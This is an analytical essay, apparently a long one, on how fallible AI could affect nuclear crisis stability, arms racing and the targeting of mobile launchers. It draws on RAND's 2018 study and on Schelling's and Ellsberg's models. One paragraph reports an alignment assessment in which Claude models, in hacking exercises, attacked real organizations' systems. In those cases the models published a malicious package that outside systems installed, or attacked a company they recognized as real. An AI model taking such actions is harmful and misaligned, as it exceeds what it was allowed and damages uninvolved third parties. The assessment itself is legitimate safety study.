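# Nuclear Deterrence and Fallible AI: Crisis Stability, Arms Racing and Escalation

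## Nuclear stability and the kind of AI in question

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 4,000 were with operational missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

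Artificial intelligence matters to this arrangement because deterrence depends so much on information about where the other side keeps its weapons, whether missiles are on their way, and what an opponent means to do next. Software that collects and interprets such information could make a surprise attack easier or a mistaken one less likely. Which effect prevails depends a good deal on how capable and reliable the software is. A 2018 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, singled out intermediate AI as the case that matters. Such AI provides many new military abilities but still makes errors and remains worse than people in at least some respects.

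### Why states hide their weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that owning hydrogen bombs does not guarantee this capability, contrary to the common opinion of the day that two sides with such bombs cancel each other out. A journalist had written that only a madman would attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, even if the attacker had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even at ten separate and heavily sheltered bases, a bomber's chance of surviving an attack on that scale would be about one in a million.

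Survival is also just one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses there, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. If a weapon has an independent 80 percent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, those chances multiply to a roughly one-in-three chance of completing its mission. An attacker can therefore weaken the threat of retaliation without destroying every missile, by cutting the communications that carry the order or improving the defenses that surviving weapons must get through.

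Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear forces and their command system rather than its cities. The most extreme is a disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy so much of the enemy's force that it cannot retaliate effectively. Concrete silos once offered decent protection against this, but they sit at known places, and the protection eroded as missiles grew more accurate. States turned to concealment instead. Mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire nuclear missiles, survive by moving and hiding, and missile submarines survive by staying undetected. Every nuclear-armed state has at least one of these, as Acton (2013) pointed out in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, and states have generally accepted lower accuracy and smaller payloads in exchange for concealment.

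Much of Russia's nuclear force depends on hiding to survive a surprise attack. In *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 892 of its deployed strategic warheads are on land-based missiles, 704 on submarine missiles and 200 at bomber bases. The accompanying table, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), lists 198 of 327 land-based launchers as mobile, and another 208 launch tubes on 13 submarines. Launchers in their garrisons and submarines in port gain little from being mobile, so the force that could survive such an attack at any given time is smaller than these totals.

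Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, compared American and Soviet forces late in the Cold War and found that the types of weapons and the way each side based them affected stability more than the overall numbers did. Cutting warheads without improving the basing could even reduce stability. If an arsenal is protected by concealment, a technology for finding it is a more direct threat than a few hundred extra enemy warheads. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 essay introducing a set of papers on the subject, adds that dense sensor networks, AI to process their data, and precise conventional missiles could together endanger mobile forces that were once vulnerable only to nuclear attack.

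### Three kinds of stability

Strategists call a nuclear relationship stable when neither side has much reason to attack, escalate or build up. Beyond that they have never settled on a definition, as Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, observes. The most useful division for present purposes comes from the RAND study itself. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, separate three conditions that operate on different timescales:

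- First-strike stability is a condition in which no state can attack out of the blue without fearing devastating retaliation.
- Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a confrontation feels pressed to strike first or escalate.
- Arms-race stability is a condition in which neither side has a strong incentive to build up its forces in response to the other. Geist and Lohn describe it as the absence of inequalities that one side could exploit.

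Analysts use "first-strike stability" and "crisis stability" inconsistently, which causes some confusion in the literature. In a 2017 talk to physicists, the nonproliferation analyst Joshua Pollack treated them as synonyms. Acton rightly distinguishes them. For Acton, first-strike stability concerns hardware, namely the hardness of silos, the accuracy of missiles and the quality of interceptors. It is necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient, because emotion, bad advice and misread signals can also push a leader toward striking first. Cold War analysts modeled the hardware at length, largely because they could quantify it.

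The economist Thomas Schelling explained the mechanism behind crisis instability in 1958 by comparing two nuclear powers to an armed homeowner and an armed burglar who surprise each other at night. Each might prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each knows that the other may shoot out of fear, which is a reason to shoot first, and each knows that the other knows this. As these suspicions compound, an advantage in going first that is too small to motivate an attack by itself can become enough to motivate one, even if neither side wants a fight.

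Acton argues that arms races and crises both reflect states' fear of losing their weapons to a first strike, but unfold at different speeds. A state with this fear can respond in several ways, and its choice depends on how much time it has.

| Time needed | Possible response | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to days | Use nuclear weapons first | No state has done so from this fear, though American and Soviet war plans included the option |
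| Hours or days | Raise alert levels; disperse bombers, launchers and submarines | China's alert of October 1969, when its defense minister feared a Soviet attack |
| Months or years | Move existing weapons | Soviet missiles sent to Cuba in 1962, partly because Khrushchev had learned of an American first-strike plan |
| Years | Build more weapons or new kinds | Mobile missiles and missile submarines |

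Measures that serve one kind of stability can damage another, and automatic retaliation is the clearest example. Suppose a state arranges for its whole surviving arsenal to launch as soon as instruments detect a nuclear explosion on its soil. The strategist Herman Kahn imagined "doomsday machines" of this sort around 1960 to show how not to conduct nuclear strategy. The arrangement is close to ideal for deterring a surprise attack outside a crisis, because the enemy cannot hope that a shaken government will hesitate or that killing the leadership first will prevent retaliation.

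In a crisis like the one over Cuba, with both sides moving nuclear forces to show resolve, a single weapon might go off, perhaps by accident or because a local commander panicked. A government still in control could find out what happened, hold back, or answer on the same scale, but this machinery would fire everything. Geist and Lohn call this kind of retaliation "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, because of the same quality that makes it such a good deterrent in calmer times. Launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands, has a milder version of this problem. Pollack notes that readiness to launch vulnerable silo missiles this way should discourage an enemy from attacking them, but also allows a false warning to start the war.

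Critics of the framework object that wars come from politics and that the properties of missiles explain very little. Acton agrees that wars come from politics, but makes the narrower claim that when a dispute has already become dangerous for other reasons, the fear of being struck first should not add another reason to attack.

A harder objection to answer is that governments often do not want stability. Gavin recalls that Schelling, while developing the idea, also advised President Kennedy to plan for using nuclear weapons in a "war of nerve" over Berlin, and that American promises to defend distant allies were hard to reconcile with accepting mutual vulnerability. According to Geist and Lohn, the United States today would like to be able to track the mobile launchers of a minor nuclear power, while Russia and China fear that the technology would improve enough to threaten their own. So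 one cannot assume that states will avoid a use of AI because it is destabilizing, since some will want it for that reason.

### The RAND workshops of 2017

Geist, a historian of Russia, and Lohn, an engineer, based their study on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, looking ahead to 2040. In Santa Monica, 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers, worked through four possible futures. In one, Russia seeks nuclear superiority after the New START treaty collapses. In another, Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons and forces an Indian army to withdraw. (New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, did lapse in February 2026, without a successor.) The 19 participants in San Francisco had more varied backgrounds. Seven identified their field as AI, five as national security, three as both and four as neither. At the last meeting, in Arlington, Virginia,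 15 people, more than half of them nuclear specialists, discussed what policymakers could do about the problems the earlier groups had raised.

Groups in San Francisco disagreed over whether AI could let a state track and target all of an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, made up mostly of nuclear-security experts, concluded that it could. Another, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, doubted it. In these systems, one neural network learns to produce fakes convincing enough to fool a second. Members of the doubtful group thought that nearly all learning systems can be deceived and that states would use this to keep their launchers hidden.

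The workshops provide limited evidence of expert opinion. They were small, RAND chose the guests and kept them anonymous, and the published study does not report how many participants held each view. Geist and Lohn warn that the AI engineers present were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so more relaxed opinions may have been underrepresented. The study is more useful for identifying the arguments than for measuring how widely experts accept them.

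Participants discussed four paths for AI. It might plateau once current techniques matured, improve steadily, leap ahead in some abilities and then stall (which the study calls "limited breakout"), or reach superintelligence, meaning machines that hopelessly outmatch people intellectually. Geist and Lohn set aside the first and last. If AI plateaued, the nuclear situation would change little. If superintelligence came, it would either save humanity from nuclear war or have many other means of destroying it, so nuclear policy would hardly matter. Steady progress and limited breakout differ in how AI develops, but by 2040 they would look much the same to a nuclear planner. In either case, machines would be better than people at some things and worse at others, and both machines and people would still make mistakes.

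The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the boundaries between these kinds of AI are less clear than they look. Geist and Lohn concede that AI might plateau only after considerable further progress, and such a plateau would raise many of the same problems as the middle paths. They take their picture of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought the final ascent to it might last hours or minutes. If it took years, states would have both intermediate AI and nuclear weapons during that time.

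### Complacents, Alarmists and Subversionists

On what the middle paths would mean for nuclear war, Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into three camps.

Complacents expect AI to change little. They argue that finding every launcher, or telling a real one from a decoy, requires data that nobody can collect, and that better software cannot make up for the missing data. They are just as doubtful about AI that judges whether an enemy is about to escalate. They argue that this judgment depends on so many things that a machine could only do it better than people if it were better at thinking in general.

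Some Alarmists would keep algorithms out of every part of nuclear decision-making, in some cases because they had worked on earlier attempts and remembered how badly the programs performed. Alarmists also make a strategic argument that does not depend on the AI working. A state that merely believes its launchers are exposed may build more weapons, or feel pressure to fire the ones it has. An Alarmist can therefore accept everything the Complacents say about data and decoys, which concerns what the machines can do, and still worry about what frightened governments will think they can do. Evidence of the machines' actual abilities would settle that worry only if the governments concerned saw it and trusted it.

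Subversionists start from the premise that an opponent can easily trick, hack or corrupt a machine-learning system. The effect on stability depends on whose AI can be deceived and whether the would-be deceiver is right about it. A state confident that it can fool the enemy's tracking software may stop worrying about its launchers, which is stabilizing. But a state confident that it can fool the enemy's early warning, the detection and assessment of a possible missile attack before it arrives, may think it could strike first and get away with it.

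### What counts as intermediate AI

The definition of intermediate AI combines several properties that a system can have separately. A program that mislabels one satellite image in a thousand is fallible, however well people do the same task. Whether it is worse than people depends on the task and on how well they do it. If trained analysts mislabel one image in fifty, the program is still fallible but labels images better than they do. Geist and Lohn expect AI to reach this position eventually in nuclear tasks, still making mistakes but fewer than the people it would replace. A system's abilities can also be uneven, so a program that labels images very well may be hopeless at explaining why the launchers in them have moved.

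These properties create different dangers. If a system errs less often than people do, there may be nobody left to catch its rare mistakes. People may still use a system that performs worse than they do because it is fast or can run around the clock. If a system's abilities are uneven, people who have seen it excel at one job may wrongly trust it with another. Geist and Lohn raised a similar concern, writing that daily success with driving directions and simple e-mails might build unwarranted confidence in AI for nuclear decisions. A good average record also offers limited reassurance when an enemy is choosing the inputs.

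RAND's qualifier "in at least some respects" should therefore be taken literally. Geist and Lohn describe the AI of the middle paths as far exceeding human capacity in increasingly complex tasks, so a system can surpass the best experts at one task, or at a hundred, and still belong to the middle case as long as it has an important weakness. This definition makes the category very wide, covering both a crude image classifier and a machine that outthinks most generals. A claim about intermediate AI means little unless the reader knows which ability is at issue and where the system is weak.

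The military uses of AI are just as varied. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February 2026 meeting at which more than 60 specialists discussed AI and nuclear weapons. The participants listed eight areas where AI could enter a nuclear force: weapons research, monitoring, advising leaders, war planning, communications, maintenance, managing personnel and supplies, and directing the weapons themselves. They judged that the risk varies greatly, from relatively low in research to potentially extreme in advising leaders.

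In *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) called the AI of their day impressive "but specialized". As of December 2026, "specialized" is out of date. In October an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *The Mathocalypse*. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. General-purpose models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. These advances weaken the Complacents' argument from complexity more than their argument from missing data, since there has still never been a nuclear exchange to learn from. AI seems to have a modest role so far inside nuclear command and control (the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which leaders learn of attacks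 and order or withhold nuclear use). Kristensen and Korda report that it is generally assumed to do mostly support work there, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, though secrecy makes this hard to check.

The same models still fail in ways that place them within the middle case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, its written reasoning treated the surroundings as simulated. Yet when Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same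 outputs one at a time, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model could recognize the evidence but discounted it while pursuing its task, a weakness that a test of knowledge or skill would miss. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the exercise allowed it. In a later reconstruction, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The models said the reconstruction was a simulation, and they were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what these rates imply for behavior on live systems.

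## How a partly effective first-strike capability affects a crisis

An AI system with serious weaknesses might still find most of an enemy's hidden launchers. Geist and Lohn suggest that such a nearly working capability could be more dangerous than one that works completely, even though the better system is a greater threat to the launchers. Their reasoning concerns what governments do while they are unsure how good the system is.

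The ability to locate and hit every enemy launcher would be so valuable that states may pursue it even if the engineering looks very difficult and the attempt alarms their rivals. A rival cannot inspect the resulting capability. It may think that the owner has no wish to attack, but it cannot be sure of this, or of what the next government will want. As the Alarmists argued, fear alone may then push the rival to act. Geist and Lohn find it plausible that AI tracking systems will land in an "uncomfortable median", too good for a rival to dismiss but not good enough to make its launchers obsolete. Such systems would give the rival cause for fear without protecting their owner from retaliation.

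Most of this is easy to accept, but the comparison with a fully effective capability also assumes that a rival facing certain defeat would give way where one facing probable defeat might fight. That is plausible in a dispute over an island, but less so when a government expects to fall whatever it does. A state that is certain to lose its missiles also has a strong reason to fire them early. A fully effective capability would create a different danger as well, because its owner could attack or dictate terms without fear of retaliation. Geist and Lohn's claim is therefore more convincing about the risk of a nuclear exchange, in which weapons land on both sides, than as a ranking of all the dangers.

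### What the system can do and what each side thinks

What a tracking system can do may differ from what its owner believes it can do, and both may differ from what the rival fears. Decisions before a strike depend on these beliefs, but the system's real performance determines how many weapons survive one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) similarly separates progress in AI from beliefs about that progress when explaining which risks states will take in adding AI to their nuclear forces.

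| What the system finds | What its owner believes | What the rival believes | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | It finds almost nothing | It finds nearly everything | The rival fires weapons that were safe all along |
| Almost nothing | It finds nearly everything | It finds almost nothing | The owner attacks and suffers retaliation |
| Nearly everything | It may well fail | It finds nearly everything | The rival fires at an owner who would have held back |
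| Nearly everything | It finds nearly everything | No such system exists | The owner attacks a rival that has taken no precautions |

If a state's first-strike system is useless but its rival fears it, the rival is the one likely to start a war. The owner could announce that the system does not work, but a state with an excellent system would say the same. Handing over the software would not settle the matter either, since the owner might have a better version elsewhere. The owner may also prefer to say nothing, because a frightened rival is easier to coerce.

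When a system is useless but its owner trusts it, a rival who knows better can expect its retaliatory force to survive, but an attack by the overconfident owner would still kill a great many of the rival's people. The rival would like to correct the mistake, but the most convincing way is to reveal how its launchers stay hidden. Geist and Lohn associate tracking systems mainly with a rival's exaggerated faith in them, and advisory software with the user's. But a state's generals can overrate its own tracking system just as easily as its advisory software.

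An effective first-strike system is safer if its owner distrusts it, but the benefit is smaller than it first appears. Generals who think the system misses one launcher in ten will probably advise against using it. But the rival can see only their satellites, exercises and budgets, not their doubts, so it may still fear a strike. Publishing the doubts might calm the rival, but would also reveal the system's weaknesses.

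The remaining case is a good system that the rival does not know about. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed it in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. If a state fills the sea with sensors or builds a large missile defense, its rivals can see this and have time to respond. They may not notice if it gets better at interpreting the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. A rival that did not notice would leave its launchers where they were, which would keep the crisis calmer but make an attack more likely to succeed. If the rival discovered its vulnerability in the middle of a confrontation, it would have no time for slower remedies, such as building new submarines.

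### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two governments that calculate coolly could still end up in a war neither wants because each fears the other will attack first, like an armed burglar and an armed homeowner who meet in the dark. In a simple model, a leader must either strike now or wait. Let peace count as zero, let F be the country's loss if it strikes first, and let S be its loss if the enemy strikes first. F is above zero because some enemy weapons would survive and retaliate. Let w be the leader's estimate of the probability that the enemy will attack if the leader waits.

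Striking leads to a certain loss of F, while waiting leads to a loss of S with probability w and otherwise no loss, so the expected loss from waiting is w × S. Striking looks better when w × S is larger than F, which is when w exceeds F/S.

Suppose that on both sides F is 80 and S is 100, so neither leader would strike first unless they thought an enemy attack was more than 80 percent likely. Now one side acquires AI that can find many of the other's launchers. Fewer of them would survive to retaliate, so the owner's F drops to 40 and its threshold to 40 percent. The vulnerable side's F is still 80, but an enemy first strike would now also destroy most of its means of retaliation. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how this would leave a state at the attacker's mercy. If this raises the vulnerable side's S to 160, its threshold falls to 50 percent,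 and one side's AI has made both sides readier to strike.

One side's threshold also affects the other side's decision. Suppose both leaders put the chance of an enemy attack at 0.45. With thresholds of 0.8, both would wait. With the new thresholds, the owner of the AI prefers to strike, because 0.45 is above 0.4, while the vulnerable side at first prefers to wait. But once the vulnerable side's leader realizes that the owner is about to strike, that leader's estimate rises to near certainty, and the vulnerable side prefers to strike too.

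*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960) makes the same comparison for American and Soviet leaders and calls the threshold the "critical risk". Its example is a proposal to place medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Ellsberg argued that these missiles would add a great deal to an American first strike but very little to retaliation, because a well-planned Soviet attack would destroy them. They would therefore do little to deter an attack by making retaliation more damaging, which was the usual argument for the proposal. They would also raise the Soviet loss from being struck first and lower the American loss from striking first, so the critical risk would be lower for both sides.

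Like those missiles, AI that tracks launchers is most useful to whoever shoots first, because many of the launchers it was following will be empty after an enemy attack. Ellsberg favored weapons with the opposite properties, such as submarines and mobile or well-protected missiles, because they make striking first worse for the enemy without making the enemy much more afraid of being struck. Kent and colleagues later based their calculus of first-strike stability on a similar comparison of how badly a country would fare if it struck first and if it waited and risked an enemy strike.

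### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, found that mutual fear does not grow without limit between players who calculate and understand each other's position, contrary to the popular version of his idea. He gave each player a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. Both attack if that chance is high enough to make either one attack in self-defense. Otherwise neither chooses to attack, and longer chains of suspicion, in which each fears that the other fears an attack, make no difference.

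In his numerical example, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being taken by surprise −0.5. When each player has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, both prefer to wait. If one player's chance rises to 80 percent, the other prefers to strike first. The player with the 80 percent chance foresees this and decides to strike too.

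The spiral does appear when fear makes a player more likely to shoot without having decided to. Nervousness has this effect on the man facing the burglar. A government can rationally produce the same effect through its warning system. If it becomes more afraid of surprise, it may tell its officers to react to weaker evidence, which raises the chance that they will mistake a false alarm for an attack. The enemy has to allow for that, and may tell its own officers to do the same. A tracking system that frightens a rival can therefore raise the risk of war even when both leaders remain well below the thresholds in the simple model.

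Schelling also found that a state can be worse off for being able to achieve surprise. In an example with the same payoffs, one player has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally and the other, steadier player has a 20 percent chance. If the steadier player can achieve surprise, its best choice is to attack. The other player knows this and attacks too, and both end up with 0. If the steadier player can't achieve surprise, its best choice is to wait, which is worth 0.08 to it, a small gain. Schelling concluded that a state in this position should reduce its own capacity for surprise in a way the enemy can see, or even improve the enemy's warning system at its own expense. AI makes it harder to reduce this capacity visibly, because other states can check that missiles are far from their borders but have no good way to check that a program has been deleted.

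### What the simple model leaves out

Ellsberg described his framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions". He warned that even if the calculations favored waiting, the estimates behind them might be wrong, circumstances might change quickly, and a government might act on impulse or lose control of a subordinate.

The most consequential simplification is assuming that peace brings no losses. A leader who waits may avoid nuclear war and still lose a conventional war, an ally or power at home. If waiting without being attacked brings a loss of L, striking looks better when w exceeds (F − L)/(S − L). For the owner of the AI, with F at 40 and S at 100, an L of 30 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.14. A leader who is already losing would therefore prefer to strike at a much lower perceived risk of attack, which is one reason to worry more about these systems in a war than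 in an ordinary diplomatic crisis. A leader might also fear what the enemy will be able to do next year. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the mere belief that advanced AI will bring a decisive advantage gives other states an incentive for preventive war.

The model also allows only two choices. Real governments can disperse their forces, negotiate, make concessions, or prepare to launch on warning so that a first strike hits empty silos. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified four general conditions under which a crisis is completely stable even though each side would do better by striking first than by being struck. An advantage in going first is therefore not enough to predict war. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that crisis dynamics depend partly on the strength of the incentives to use nuclear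 weapons first, so a model built around those incentives suits some crises much better than others. The model also starts with the crisis already under way, so it leaves out how often crises occur. Davis, in a 1989 study for RAND, defined first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody will launch a large nuclear attack over a period such as a century, which depends on how rare crises are as well as on what leaders do in them.

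Damage that both sides suffer regardless of who starts the war also affects the decision to strike first. Suppose that any nuclear war would do each side a further 300 in damage through a collapse of the climate and harvests. The owner's F and S rise from 40 and 100 to 340 and 400, and its threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.85. A shared catastrophe restrains both sides as long as waiting offers a real chance of avoiding it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the race to build artificial general intelligence and finds no such restraint, because each competitor expects the other to go ahead anyway, so the shared damage does not affect its decision. The same happens in the nuclear model if w reaches 1. Leaders who are convinced that war is coming can affect only whether they suffer F or S, so damage common to both outcomes gives them no reason to hold back.

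### Why an attacker would hesitate

An attacker must destroy every target to avoid any retaliation, and even a small chance of failure against each one can make that unlikely. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. At 95 percent per target, it is 0.6 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each.

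Sending two weapons at each target helps if the weapons are unreliable, but not if the launcher is somewhere other than the targeted location. If each weapon independently has a 95 percent chance of destroying its target, two weapons have a 99.75 percent chance of destroying each target and the attacker has a 78 percent chance of destroying all 100.

A tracking system's failures are also unlikely to be independent, because the same software examines every image. If it has never learned to recognize launchers under a certain kind of cover, it may miss all the launchers under that cover. Shared errors can make a perfect strike more likely for a given average success rate. A system that finds either every launcher or none, and averages 95 percent, would produce a perfect strike 95 percent of the time, against 0.6 percent if its errors were independent. But possible blind spots also limit the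 chance of a perfect strike. If there is a 5 percent chance that one method of hiding defeats the system, the chance of a perfect strike is at most 95 percent, even if the system finds every launcher hidden in any other way.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any leader would risk a country on odds like these. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had also overcome every countermeasure, including ones the American side hadn't thought of. A single missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the plan. The attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and silos at nearly the same time, and could not rehearse against the real targets.

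A plan to disable the enemy's command system by hacking would also be hard to test. Testing the malware on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack, so the attacker would have to use a copy, which would only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret network. Even if the hack worked, it might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister for the commander to open after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country, and the letter may order a nuclear response.

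This is a strong argument against a surprise attack when the alternative is peace, but it is weaker in a severe crisis. A leader who thinks an enemy strike is probable may prefer attacking with an unreliable system that halves the damage to waiting and suffering all of it. The owner's caution also does not control what the vulnerable rival does. The rival cannot see that caution, and if it has misjudged the system, it may fear an attack that no one is considering.

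How people treat unknown odds may widen this gap. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) found that in highly ambiguous situations, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they estimate. For the owner, the worst outcome is that the tracking system fails during the attack, while for the rival it is that the system works.

Suppose both sides think the system has an even chance of working. If it works, the owner's F is 40 and the rival's S is 160; if it fails, they are 80 and 100 as before. Averaging the two cases gives a threshold of 0.60 for the owner and about 0.62 for the rival. If each side instead responds to this uncertainty by acting as if its own worst case were 75 percent likely, the owner's threshold rises to 0.70, making it more cautious, and the rival's falls to 0.55, making it more willing to fire.

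Even so, a frightened rival has reason not to strike first, because its stronger enemy would still have plenty of weapons to retaliate. This is why the rival's F stays at 80 in the example. Dispersing launchers, raising alert levels or giving commanders more authority would usually make more sense. Winter-Levy notes that such measures protect a retaliatory force but also make accidents more likely. The rival's fear is therefore more likely to cause a war through an accident or a misreading than through a deliberate first strike.

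### Limiting the damage

A disarming strike has to destroy all of the opponent's weapons, while a strike to limit damage only has to destroy enough of them to make the retaliation less harmful. A system that is hopeless for disarming an opponent can therefore still be useful for limiting damage. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and the outcomes are independent, it has a 0.6 percent chance of destroying them all but about a 62 percent chance of leaving five or fewer.

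Strategists disagree about whether that difference should matter. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant academic view is that it should not. On this view, if AI allowed the United States to destroy 90 percent of Russian or Chinese weapons, the other 10 percent would still devastate the country, so threatening those weapons is pointless as well as dangerous. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They add that a president could threaten escalation more credibly if the United States could limit the damage, or if the enemy believed it could. Winter-Levy says that damage limitation has long been US government policy. How much damage is unacceptable is a political question, and a leader's answer may change with the stakes.

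Missile defense makes a partly effective strike more attractive. Lalwani thinks American defenses would probably stop a single intercontinental missile but would do far worse against a barrage. A first strike that cut the enemy's retaliation from hundreds of missiles to a handful would bring it closer to what the defenses can handle, although decoys among the surviving missiles could still overwhelm them.

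The older objection to damage limitation is its cost. Glenn Kent, the lead author of the 1988 calculus, had studied the subject for the Pentagon as a brigadier general. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study concluded that the Soviet Union could offset any American spending on damage limitation by enlarging its attack, and for less money. The finding helped shift American policy toward protecting the country's ability to retaliate. Better tracking could change that if it made enemy launchers cheaper to find than to replace or hide.

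Intermediate AI is more plausibly used for a strike to limit damage, because such a strike does not require near-certainty. In the simple model, an owner whose F falls from 80 to 40 still expects terrible losses, but strikes anyway once w is high enough. The difficulty of a perfect strike is therefore much less reassuring when leaders already expect a nuclear war than when they are at peace.

### Coercion without an attack

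A state can also benefit from a first-strike capability without using it. Geist and Lohn cite the naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who thought force most effective when it is "known to exist but is not brandished". A rival that fears losing its retaliatory force may make concessions before anyone issues a threat. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider the extreme case, in which one country can disable every other country's nuclear arsenal. That country could demand tribute from other states or annex their territory.

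A partly effective first-strike capability would probably give a state much less leverage in a crisis than a fully effective one. Powell (2003) examined a related question, how much a national missile defense would help the United States in a crisis with a small, new nuclear power. He concluded that it would give Washington somewhat more freedom of action and make the opponent more likely to back down, but that these effects would be modest unless the defenses were very good. Winter-Levy argues that the outcomes of disputes between nuclear states depend less on who is stronger than on who cares more and will run greater risks. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the two countries have had little success forcing it to give up anything it values highly. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949 but did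 not use it to attack the Soviet Union.

Coercion becomes more plausible if the owner can threaten the rival's launchers with conventional missiles, because the threat of a conventional attack is more believable than the threat of a nuclear one. Geist and Lohn describe three ways the threat could nevertheless lead to nuclear war. The rival might fire its nuclear weapons before losing them. It might ride out a conventional strike that failed to disarm it and retaliate with the weapons it had left. The crisis might also lead to accidental nuclear use.

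An owner that relies on coercion has little reason to correct a rival's exaggerated fears, because a useless system can extract the same concessions as a good one as long as the rival believes it works. There is a limit to this bluff because, in the model, the belief that persuades a rival to concede also raises its S to 160 and lowers its threshold for striking from 0.8 to 0.5. Whether the rival concedes or strikes may then depend on how much it thinks it would lose by backing down, and the owner knows even less about that than about its own AI.

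## Finding mobile launchers and submarines

Whether a rival has good reason to fear a tracking system depends partly on physics and partly on the rival's own habits. To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must detect it, identify it, keep track of it, pass its location to a weapon, and strike before it moves too far. AI helps a great deal with some of these steps and very little with others. Missile submarines pose the same problem, but seawater blocks most of the signals that searchers use on land.

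### From detection to strike

The first two steps suit AI well. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and other data than its analysts can process. Training examples are also easy to find, because states parade their launchers through their capitals. The later steps depend more on equipment.

| Step | Where AI helps | What still limits the attacker |
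|---|---|---|
| Detect the launcher | Searching all incoming images and signals | Whether a sensor is looking at the right place |
| Identify it | Telling launchers from other heavy vehicles | How much detail the sensor can record |
| Keep track of it | Predicting routes and matching new sightings to old ones | Gaps in coverage, tunnels and other cover |
| Pass on its location | Preparing and updating target plans | Communications, which an enemy can jam or attack |
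| Strike before it moves away | Guiding the weapon during its final approach | The weapon's speed and its distance from the target |

Accurate identification matters because very few heavy vehicles are missile launchers. Suppose a system examines 100 launchers and 99,900 ordinary trucks, and misidentifies 1 percent of each group. It will flag 99 launchers and 999 trucks, and an attacker who aimed three warheads at every flagged vehicle would need almost 3,300. If the system wrongly flagged only one truck in 10,000, the attacker would need about 330, a reduction that few hardware improvements could match.

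But, as with Wohlstetter's hurdles, the chances of success at each step multiply. If AI raises the chance at the first three steps from 80 to 99 percent while the last two stay at 80, the share of launchers destroyed rises from about a third to 62 percent. Even flawless software at those three steps would raise the share only to 64 percent unless the communications and weapons also improved.

In the late 1980s, the United States tried to use AI to plan nuclear strikes on Soviet mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn describe the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which was built around expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. The programs were to turn reconnaissance data into targeting plans, which B-2 bomber crews would then have carried out.

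### How far a launcher can drive

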